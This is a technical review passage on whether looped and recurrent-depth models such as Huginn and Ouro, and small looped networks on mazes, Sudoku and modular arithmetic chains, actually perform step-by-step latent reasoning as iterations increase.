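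Iterations can improve a written step by refining the state of the token the model is about to produce, and by refining the keys and values that this token reads from earlier text. Jin and colleagues separated these two effects in the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro, after fine-tuning it so that new tokens could skip the early loops. The model solved 74.9% of GSM8K when every token went through only the first two loops, and 85.3% when each new token used only the last two loops but could read earlier tokens that had completed all four. Much of the benefit of looping therefore comes from processing the preceding text thoroughly, including the model's own written steps.

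Extra loops can also help when the model answers without writing out its reasoning. Merin found that the smaller Ouro's accuracy on GSM8K in this setting was 6.5% after one loop, 20.0% after two, 22.5% after three and 23.0% after four. Most of the gain came from the second loop, which also improved scores on benchmarks without arithmetic. This looks more like a general improvement in the model's predictions than like each loop adding one more step of calculation.

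### Tasks that level off early or late

Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn came close to its best score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage, after about 8 recurrences. Their main results table seems to contradict this, with the HellaSwag score rising from 48.65% after 16 recurrences to 65.21% after 32. Scores on OpenBookQA, a science test, jump in the same way. The most likely explanation is that the rows use different scoring methods, since the standard evaluation software reports both raw accuracy and accuracy adjusted for answer length.

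On ARC-Challenge, the number of useful recurrences depended on how many examples were in the prompt. Accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 recurrences with no examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Geiping and colleagues interpret this as the model reasoning about more information. The result shows that later recurrences can be useful, but the attention layers also have more text to combine when the prompt is longer, which could take more recurrences without any chain of reasoning.

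### Why one recurrence is a weak baseline

The rise from 0% at one recurrence to 34.80% at 32 overstates what the loop adds, because Huginn had almost no training in making predictions after one recurrence. Its developers sampled the training depth using a formula that gives a depth of 1 about once in 78,000 draws. The main run had about 47,000 steps, so the model may never have trained at that depth.

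McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, provide a direct illustration. They took TinyLlama, an ordinary transformer with 22 layers, kept 16 of them, and turned the middle eight into a recurrent block. They then trained four versions on the same 50 billion tokens of mathematical text, with different average depths. These are the versions' GSM8K scores:

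| Recurrences in the test | Trained around 4 | Trained around 8 | Trained around 16 | Trained around 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6% | 15.2% | 11.4% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 32.4% | 34.3% | 32.4% | 24.2% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 42.2% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 37.7% | 40.9% | 43.9% | 45.3% |
| 32 | 37.9% | 41.0% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

In the first row, all four versions do the same amount of computation per token, but the score falls by two-thirds as the training depth increases. The original 22-layer model, which McLeish and colleagues trained on the same text without a loop, scored 26.6% in a single pass, so a model can evidently do much more in one pass if its training requires it.

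Dau and colleagues found the same effect in Sona, a small looped model they had first trained only at its full depth of eight block applications. Training it for 1,000 more steps at random depths shrank the gap in prediction error between one application and eight by 91%. Most of the reduction came from better predictions after one application, and the rest came from somewhat worse predictions at full depth.

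Geiping and colleagues also report that Huginn's scores at one recurrence barely changed between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens, while its strict GSM8K score at 32 recurrences rose from 9.02% to 34.80%. They conclude that the later improvement comes entirely from the iterations. But training almost never uses one recurrence, so it does little to optimize the model for that setting, and this comparison has the same weakness.

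### Comparisons with ordinary transformers

A better baseline is the fixed-depth twin, a model with Huginn's architecture that Geiping and colleagues trained to pass through the core block only once. They stopped training it at 180 billion tokens and compared it with Huginn at the same point in training. On GSM8K with written reasoning, Huginn scored 9.02% under strict scoring and 10.24% under flexible scoring, while the twin scored 1.82% and 2.20%.

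The twin matches Huginn in parameter count, training data and number of training tokens, but it was trained to use a single pass. A token passes through 8 layers in the twin and 132 in Huginn at 32 recurrences. Huginn needed between eight and nine times as much computation per training token, according to the formula McLeish and colleagues use for training computation. The twin was also trained with settings that the developers had adjusted to make the recurrent model work. The comparison therefore shows that using the block many times is better than using it once, but not that looping is a better use of computation than a larger ordinary model.

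Huginn led the twin by 2.2 percentage points on ARC-Challenge and by 7.4 on SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts. Yet Geiping and colleagues write that the advantage is especially pronounced on harder tasks such as ARC-Challenge, and smaller on SciQ. Their description fits only if one measures from the 25% that guessing would achieve, since on ARC-Challenge the twin scored 2 points above that level and Huginn scored 4 points above it.

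*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compared looped and ordinary models trained from scratch with equal computing budgets. The ordinary models were better at factual knowledge at every budget, and their lead generally grew with the number of recurrences in the looped models. In reading comprehension, looped models with 2 or 4 recurrences did about as well as the ordinary ones, but those with 8 did worse. Neither design was consistently better at mathematical word problems or simple reasoning tests.

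McLeish and colleagues found that, for the same training computation, retrofitted looped versions of TinyLlama, OLMo and Llama could reach higher mathematics scores than the original models. With TinyLlama, the best looped versions scored about 45% on GSM8K, against 26.6% for the original after the same mathematical training. The lead on GSM8K was smaller, 51.2% against 45.2%, when the training text included general material as well as mathematics. Outside mathematics, the loop gave little or no advantage, with 45.1% against 45.3% on HellaSwag. Most of the looped models' gains came within the first four to eight recurrences, as the table above shows.

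Looping adds computation but no parameters for storing facts, which may explain why it helps more with mathematics than with knowledge. Zhu and colleagues trained small models to memorise invented biographies and found that they stored about 2 bits of information per parameter with or without looping. In a separate test, small models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23. A two-layer block run six times was right on 78.0% of the hardest expressions, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary 12-layer model that did the same amount of computation. A six-layer block run twice scored only 35.1%, so the advantage depended on the size of the block and how many times it was run.

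### Ouro past its trained depth

Huginn and the retrofitted models keep their accuracy when they run for more iterations than in training, but Ouro, whose states drift after the four loops it was trained for, loses accuracy. Zhu and colleagues ran Ouro for up to eight loops on MMLU and on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems that the Thinking models solve with long written reasoning.

| Loops | MMLU, Ouro-2.6B | OlympiadBench, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | OlympiadBench, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking |
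|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.55% | 18.96% | 2.22% |
| 2 | 67.63% | 68.59% | 59.70% |
| 3 | 73.57% | 75.56% | 70.67% |
| 4 | 74.60% | 76.44% | 71.55% |
| 5 | 74.43% | 71.85% | 72.30% |
| 6 | 73.79% | 69.19% | 69.48% |
| 7 | 72.92% | 57.63% | 69.04% |
| 8 | 72.24% | 39.26% | 66.81% |

The larger model lost only 2 points on MMLU but almost half its score on OlympiadBench. A written solution contains many tokens and can fail at any of them, so a small loss of quality per token does more damage there than on MMLU, where the answer is a single choice. This cannot fully explain the drop, because the smaller Thinking model lost only 5 points on the same problems. In the eight-model comparison, the larger model's steps had shrunk more by the sixth loop than the smaller model's, so shrinking steps do not guarantee that further loops are harmless.

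The scores after one loop are consistent with the finding that most of Ouro's answer tokens are already final by then, because in that measurement each token could draw on earlier text that the model had processed at full depth. Here the model stopped after one loop on every token, so errors accumulated.

Kolawole and colleagues confirmed the contrast between the two designs in independent runs. Running the smaller Ouro for six loops instead of four lowered its accuracy by 12.6 points on one set of 500 questions and 14.2 on another. The retrofitted OLMo-2 kept its accuracy across different numbers of loops.

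### Halving Huginn's depth

Dau and colleagues measured Huginn's prediction loss on 200 mathematical documents at depths from 1 to 32. The loss for a token is $-\ln p$ nats, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and 10% gives 2.30.

| Recurrences | Average loss (nats) | Excess over 32 recurrences | Correct next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
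| 1 | 2.9942 | 1.8414 | 36.20% |
| 2 | 2.2485 | 1.0957 | 48.97% |
| 4 | 1.5897 | 0.4369 | 61.29% |
| 8 | 1.2376 | 0.0848 | 69.01% |
| 16 | 1.1546 | 0.0018 | 70.98% |
| 32 | 1.1528 | 0 | 70.96% |

Halving the depth from 32 to 16 recurrences raises the loss by 0.0018 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 31.58% to 31.52%. (Another passage of the paper gives slightly different losses and an increase of 0.0009 nats.) Dau and colleagues attribute the small increase to the damping they had found in their noise tests (a factor of 0.892 per recurrence). After recurrence 16, the steps are less than 3% of the state's length, so stopping there discards very little.

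Up to that point, each recurrence removes roughly a third to two-fifths of the remaining excess loss. *Parcae* fitted the same kind of curve to its own models:

$$\mathcal{L}(T) = \mathcal{L}_\infty + Z e^{-zT}$$

$T$ is the number of recurrences, $\mathcal{L}_\infty$ is the loss that more recurrences cannot reduce, $Z$ sets the size of the improvement, and $z$ sets its speed. Refinement would produce this shape if every pass corrected the same share of the remaining error. But as with the smooth rise in probe accuracy, averaging could hide sudden drops in loss on individual tokens.

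Loss depends more on depth in some models than in others. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) reports that Ouro's loss fell by 0.318 bits per byte between an average of 2.44 loops and 4 loops. In a 370-million-parameter model trained at random depths, it fell by only 0.020 between 3 loops and 8. Loss fell more steeply with depth when the maximum training depth was higher, so looped models do not inherently have flat loss curves.

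### What an average loss can hide

A difference of 0.0018 nats could come from a large gain on a few important tokens. If the last 16 recurrences raised the probability of the correct token from 15% to 90% at one position in a thousand and changed nothing else, the average loss would fall by this amount. In solutions 200 tokens long, such a token would appear in about one solution in five, and it might be the digit that determines the answer.

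Jin and colleagues' experiments with Ouro show that small differences per token can matter this much. The researchers fed the model text it had written at full depth and checked how often a shortened version predicted the same next token. Agreement was 95.4% using only the first two loops and 98.4% using the last two with fully processed context. This 3-point gap corresponded to the gap of more than 10 points in GSM8K accuracy described above. When the last two loops were used, the remaining disagreements were concentrated in the 6% of tokens on which the full model gave its top choice a probability below 50%.

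Huginn's GSM8K scores are a check that does not depend on average loss. Going from 16 to 32 recurrences raised accuracy from 38.2% to 39.1%, or about 12 more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Recurrences 17 to 32 therefore seem to add little, even on problems where a few tokens decide the result. The main evidence that they sometimes help comes from ARC-Challenge with many examples in the prompt.

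### Repeating one iteration

Dau and colleagues also asked whether the iterations in Sona perform different computations. Sona has two recurrent blocks and normally runs each four times. Stopping it early both reduces the number of updates to the state and gives the prediction head a kind of state it wasn't trained on. They therefore designed a control that always applies a block eight times. It runs the first few iterations as usual, then repeats the last of them until it reaches eight.

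| What Sona runs | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| The first iteration, then stops | 2.9202 |
| The first iteration, eight times | 2.2930 |
| The first four iterations, then the fourth repeated | 2.2851 |
| Both blocks, four iterations each | 1.4390 |

Replacing the four different iterations with one repeated iteration raises the loss by only 0.0079 nats, while repeating the first iteration instead of stopping after it lowers the loss by 0.6272 nats. At two later stages of training, the four different iterations did slightly worse than the repeated one, so the effect of using different iterations is close to zero and changes sign during training.

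Yet Sona's iterations change the state in clearly different directions. Dau and colleagues measured a participation ratio of 6.24 for the eight changes, where 1 would mean they were all parallel and 8 would mean they were all perpendicular. A path that keeps turning is therefore weak evidence that each turn helps the prediction.

Iterations within a block share their weights and are distinguished by a learned signal that marks the current iteration. The 0.0079 nats mainly measure the value of that signal. The control doesn't show that the extra passes do nothing, because a repeated iteration still works on an updated state and can compute something new each time. The comparison also leaves out the second block, without which Sona predicts much worse.

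Dau and colleagues describe Sona as undertrained, because it had completed 40,000 of 110,000 planned training steps. They measured loss because its task accuracy was too low to be informative. They do not extend the finding to Huginn. More recurrences reduce Huginn's loss by 1.84 nats, and errors in the confidence of its early predictions explain none of that reduction. The control cannot distinguish repeating the same iteration from running different ones in Huginn, because Huginn's block receives no step number, so every recurrence already applies the same function.

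## Small models trained on problems with known step-by-step solutions

It is hard to say what Huginn's hidden states should contain halfway through a word problem, so a failure to find reasoning steps there is hard to interpret. When a problem has a standard procedure, the correct intermediate results are known, and researchers can check whether a looped network computes them. An easy check is to compare the network's answers, including its mistakes, with those of the procedure. A stricter check is to look for the intermediate results in the right order. The strictest is to change one of them, as Massoli and colleagues did with chains of made-up facts.

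### Running sums and small mazes

In an early study, *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) tested whether a looped network trained on easy problems could solve harder ones by running longer. The networks read a string of bits and output, at each position, 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, the correct output is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Networks trained on 32-bit strings solved more than 90% of longer ones when given extra iterations. On a 40-bit string, the early output bits settled first and the last ones settled only at the eleventh and final iteration, much as if the network were working from left to right.

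The order in which the bits become correct is weaker evidence than it looks. Each layer of these convolutional networks combines only neighbouring positions, so information moves a few positions per iteration. The last bit depends on the first, so no method could reliably get it right before information from the first bit had reached it. Early bits would therefore tend to become correct first whatever procedure the network had learned.

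In the maze task, the network receives a picture of a maze and marks the path from start to finish. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 9×9-pixel mazes with 20 iterations. The networks solved about half of a set of 13×13 mazes, and over 70% with five more iterations. But networks of this kind often lost the correct answer when they ran for much longer. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this failure overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*.

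Bansal and colleagues kept networks from getting worse when run for too many iterations by making two changes, both similar to features of Huginn's design. They supplied the maze again at every iteration, and they often started training from a state the loop had reached after a random number of iterations, so that it learned to improve any state instead of following a fixed schedule. The best networks solved 97% of 59×59 mazes, compared with 83% without the second change. Without the first, the networks failed on mazes this large. One network solved 74% of 201×201 mazes, and solving an 801×801 example took 20,000 iterations.

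In one experiment, researchers replaced the loop's state after 50 iterations with the state it had reached on a different maze. The network returned to solving the original maze, which was still supplied as input. Huginn likewise follows the new input when its encoded prompt is changed partway through a run. The maze networks clearly carry out long computations, so following the current input is not by itself evidence against a learned procedure.

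### Path independence as a predictor

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, proposed that loops benefit from extra iterations when their long-run behaviour does not depend on the starting state. To measure this, let $z^*(x, z_0)$ be the state the loop reaches on problem $x$ from the start $z_0$. Their alignment score is

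$$\text{AA} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,x'}\Big[\cos\big(z^*(x, 0),\; z^*(x, z^*(x', 0))\big)\Big]$$

The second run starts from the final state for another problem, $x'$, which is a harder test than starting from random noise. A score of 1 means the final states of both runs point in the same direction.

Across many networks, higher scores went with higher accuracy on harder problems, provided the loop ran long enough. On 13×13 mazes, for example, a network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze, while one with a score of 0.32 solved 87%. Anil and colleagues then searched for starting states that would make the networks fail. The first network still solved every maze, but the second solved none.

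The researchers retrained 12 running-sum networks to test whether path independence causes the improvement. Training with random starting states and random depths raised both the path-independence score and accuracy. Penalizing networks for reaching similar final states from different starts lowered both. The penalty may have reduced accuracy in other ways, since two runs on the same problem should end with the same answer, but the effects in both directions are fairly good evidence that path independence causes the improvement.

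Huginn's training also used random starting states and random depths, which may help explain its path independence. But path independence doesn't imply that Huginn should generalise like a maze solver, because a loop that skips the difficult part of every problem can also be path-independent.

### Correct answers without a fixed point

Bansal and colleagues believed that their networks converged to a fixed point. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues ran one of those maze networks for 3,400 iterations and counted the clusters and holes in the shape formed by the last 400 states. These counts distinguish a single point from a pair of points or a ring.

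On 100 mazes of each size, the state usually ended up alternating between two points, as it did on 79 of the 9×9 mazes and 98 of the 59×59 mazes. It reached a fixed point on 15 of the smallest mazes and none of the larger ones. Yet after 3,000 iterations the network solved every test maze of the type it had trained on, up to 99×99. A network from Anil and colleagues' study always reached a fixed point but became less accurate on mazes larger than 59×59.

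A network can therefore solve a problem correctly without settling into one state, as long as every state in its cycle decodes to the same answer. A stopping rule that requires the steps to shrink would never stop this network. By analogy, an orbit in Huginn does not necessarily mean that the computation has failed. Knutson and colleagues found no relation between the kind of cycle and accuracy, so the maze cycles do not show that the motion is useful either.

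They also asked which procedure the network had learned. One candidate is dead-end filling, which repeatedly blocks every square with only one open neighbour, apart from the start and finish, until only the path is left. This fails in mazes with loops, because the squares in a loop never become dead ends. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, the network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, even where both were wrong. The shared mistakes are better evidence that the network learned dead-end filling than the shared correct answers, which any good solver would produce.

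In every training maze, the start was a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues gave the start several open neighbours, dead-end filling still worked, but the network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. The network had learned something that matches dead-end filling on one family of mazes but not in general. Adding a few mazes with loops to the training data made new networks much better at mazes with loops but worse at larger mazes, and Knutson and colleagues could not identify the procedure those networks used.

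### Equilibrium Reasoners

In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) make the strongest claim for a link between the state settling and the model solving the problem. They propose that a loop generalises when training gives it attractors that correspond to valid solutions. An attractor is a state, or a small set of states, that nearby states move towards. The definition includes cycles, so the maze network above is not a counterexample. More iterations bring the state closer to an attractor, and restarting the loop gives it another chance to reach a correct attractor if it was heading for a wrong one.

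The problems were very hard Sudoku puzzles and 30×30 mazes, each maze with a single shortest path. The starting point was the Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller relative of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Both are puzzle solvers that keep two latent states and update one more often than the other.

Repeating the same weights greatly improved accuracy on new puzzles. An ordinary network with 42 separate blocks solved 94% of its training Sudokus but only 2.6% of new ones, while two blocks repeated 21 times solved 32.6% of new ones. Running the loop 16 times longer, and updating the weights after each segment of the run, raised this to 74.7%. The effect of the two-speed design depended on how the model was trained: it added only about two points in one setup and lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 69.8% in another. Huang and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Ren and Liu, which links failures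 of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model to violations of the fixed-point property and to puzzles with several fixed points.

To make the correct attractors easier to reach, Huang and colleagues trained with random starting states and added a little noise at every iteration. They then increased the number of iterations and starts in testing.

| Training and test settings | Sudoku | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
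| Tiny Recursive Model, 16 iterations | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| Random starting states added in training | 86.0% | 68.6% |
| Random starting states and noise | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| The same model, 64 iterations | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| 64 iterations from each of 128 starts | 99.8% | 93.0% |

With many starts, the software can choose an answer by majority vote or pick the run whose state changed least over the last three iterations. Neither method uses the rules of Sudoku. The 99.8% accuracy comes from restarting a much shorter loop, although the paper's abstract links an accuracy above 99% to a depth of 40,000 layers. A single run of 1,024 iterations, or about 43,000 layers, solved 96.1% of a sample of 2,048 puzzles.

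### Whether the attractors cause the gains

Runs in which the hidden state settled more closely were more often correct. By itself, this could mean only that the hidden state settles sooner on easy puzzles, which the model also solves more often.

The training changes are better evidence, but path independence seems to matter more on one task than the other. On mazes, the changes reduced the dependence of accuracy on the starting state from 28.6 percentage points to 1.3 and nearly doubled accuracy. On Sudoku, they reduced it from 3.6 points to 0.1, but accuracy rose by less than 2 points. Random starts and noise also add variety to the training, which might improve generalisation regardless of their effect on the attractors.

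Another comparison used an older maze benchmark, in which many mazes have several shortest paths but the training data mark only one as correct. Models trained on it gained nothing from extra iterations, which Huang and colleagues attribute to competing attractors. The result fits their account, but the models compared also differed in size and setup. A more direct test would move a state from near a wrong solution to near the right one and check whether the loop then completes the puzzle.

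The attractors can be incorrect solutions. In the original Tiny Recursive Model, some runs settled firmly on incorrect grids, so choosing the most settled run could do worse than a majority vote. Settling became a good guide to correctness only after the training changes. *DART* (2026), which applies adversarial training to the same easy-to-hard problem, likewise identifies the severe imbalance between valid and invalid solutions as a central difficulty.

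### Iterative algorithms and search

An iterative algorithm repeatedly applies a rule that moves the state towards a solution. Dead-end filling, for example, never proposes a path and later rejects it. A search generates candidates, compares them with one another or with the problem's rules, and rejects those that fail. Either can take many iterations, so a long computation is not evidence of search.

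Huang and colleagues show one run in which the Tiny Recursive Model seems to try out alternatives, which they describe as "erase then retry". One Sudoku cell switched between 2 and 6 over 32 steps, with a 3 at step 8, before the grid became consistent. Cells that repeatedly adjust to their neighbours could switch in the same way without any search. If the model were testing 6 as a guess, the entries that followed from that guess should disappear together when the model rejects it, but a single run cannot establish that pattern.

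The model's results are also evidence against a close match with conventional search. The puzzles are rated by how much backtracking an ordinary solver needs, and the model solved some of the hardest but failed on some easier ones.

Running the loop from 128 starts is a simple search in which the software around the model generates candidates, compares them and discards all but one. No run uses the results of another. The maze and Sudoku studies do not show a model holding and comparing several candidates within a single trajectory, which is what Huginn's designers hoped for when they wrote of exploring multiple directions.

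### Latent thoughts on a chain of calculations

A test of serial reasoning needs a problem in which each result depends on the one before. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used the rule

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 4, 9 and 7, the intermediate result is 4 × 9 + 1 = 37. The answer is 37 × 7 + 1 = 260, which leaves 10.

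A three-layer transformer trained with CODI, which feeds hidden states back in place of written words, learned to work in two modes. In one mode it wrote out every result, and in the other it answered after six latent thoughts. During training, CODI also pulled the two modes' hidden states just before the answer towards each other.

With three inputs, the intermediate result was readable at all six latent thoughts. Liang and Pan then replaced a hidden state with one from a problem that had the same last input but a different intermediate result. The model gave the other problem's answer in 90% of cases when they swapped the state at the marker before the first thought, 80% at the first thought and 72% at the second. At the fifth thought, it did so in only 0.5% of cases, although the result was still readable there. The later copies may have been redundant, since the model could still use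 the unaltered earlier ones to answer. The last input bypassed the latent thoughts and went directly to the position where the model answers.

With four inputs, both intermediate results usually appeared, and in the right order. This is good evidence of a latent procedure, because the model represents the correct values in sequence and uses them. But in some training runs, only the later result appeared.

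With five or more inputs, the full chain disappeared and only the last one or two intermediate results remained readable, even with 32 inputs. Allowing up to 20 latent thoughts did not reliably produce a longer chain.

### Why the model could skip the early steps

Liang and Pan explain the shortcut by how much information each step loses. Multiplying by 25 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 gives 0 if the previous result was even and 25 if it was odd. If the multiplier $x$ and the modulus $m$ have greatest common divisor $d$, the step merges every $d$ possible values into one. With a modulus of 50, 29 of the 49 possible multipliers lose information this way. The chance that none of the last three steps loses information is $(20/49)^3$, or about 7%. A model can therefore often do well by keeping a rough summary of the early inputs and working through the last few.

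With a prime modulus, no step loses information. The table compares accuracy on problems of up to 32 inputs with the share of multipliers that lose information, which is calculated from the rule.

| Modulus | Multipliers that lose information | Accuracy with latent thoughts | Accuracy with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 0% | 8.7% | 100% |
| 49 | 13% | 20.0% | 100% |
| 46 | 51% | 16.7% | 93.6% |
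| 50 | 59% | 44.0% | 100% |
| 48 | 66% | 91.1% | 100% |

The accuracy results fit the amount of information lost better than they fit the contrast between prime and composite numbers that Liang and Pan emphasise. Accuracy was also low with 46 and 49, which are composite. With 49, few multipliers lose any information, and with 46, nearly all of those that do only merge pairs of values. Other factors must matter too, since accuracy with the prime 43 was only 29% even with written steps.

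Liang and Pan found the same pattern outside modular arithmetic, in chains of arbitrary lookup tables. When some tables mapped different states to the same state, CODI showed the full chain on short problems and only its end on long ones. When every table was reversible, CODI did not show even the end of the chain on long problems.

CODI's latent thoughts differ from Huginn's recurrences in where they store results. Each thought is a new position in the sequence that later positions can attend to, so the model can store one result at the first thought and the next at the fourth. Huginn would have to carry an earlier result forward in a single token's state or recompute it. CODI also learned from written intermediate results. When Liang and Pan removed that training signal along with hidden-state matching, the readable results near the end of the chain disappeared.

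### What carries over to language models

The findings about fixed points in small models are a reason not to judge a language model's reasoning by whether its hidden states converge. Re-reading the input also seems to have the same effect in language models as in small models.

The large gains from extra iterations have not carried over to language models. Huginn's accuracy on grade-school mathematics barely changes after 16 recurrences, whereas the maze networks keep improving for thousands of iterations. Part of the reason is how far information can move in each iteration. In Bansal and colleagues' running-sum networks, it can move about five positions, so the last of 512 bits cannot depend on the first until about iteration 100. The networks needed about 200 iterations to solve most strings of that length. Attention can connect any two tokens in a single layer, so a language model does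 not have to loop for longer when the prompt is longer. The maze networks also had a single task, in which larger cases can be solved by repeating one rule. General text probably offers few opportunities to do this.

The difficulty with problems that have several correct solutions may not carry over to language models either. A maze network has to mark one whole route at once, while a language model can spread probability over several next tokens and choose one before it continues.

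Massoli and colleagues showed that small looped transformers can learn real chains of steps. Huang and colleagues cite experiments by Kohli and colleagues (2026) in which recurrent-depth transformers generalised to greater reasoning depths but could also overthink. These results show that the architecture allows a latent procedure, but they don't show that training on general text produces one. Liang and Pan leave open whether their findings extend to looped transformers.

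Their results suggest how to design a fairer test for Huginn. Lu and colleagues used sums with only two steps, which is within the range where CODI's intermediate results were clearest, but many of those sums are easy to memorise. Longer problems would reduce that risk, but an intermediate result may then be missing because the answer barely depends on it. A good test problem would therefore have steps that preserve information and that the model cannot reorder.
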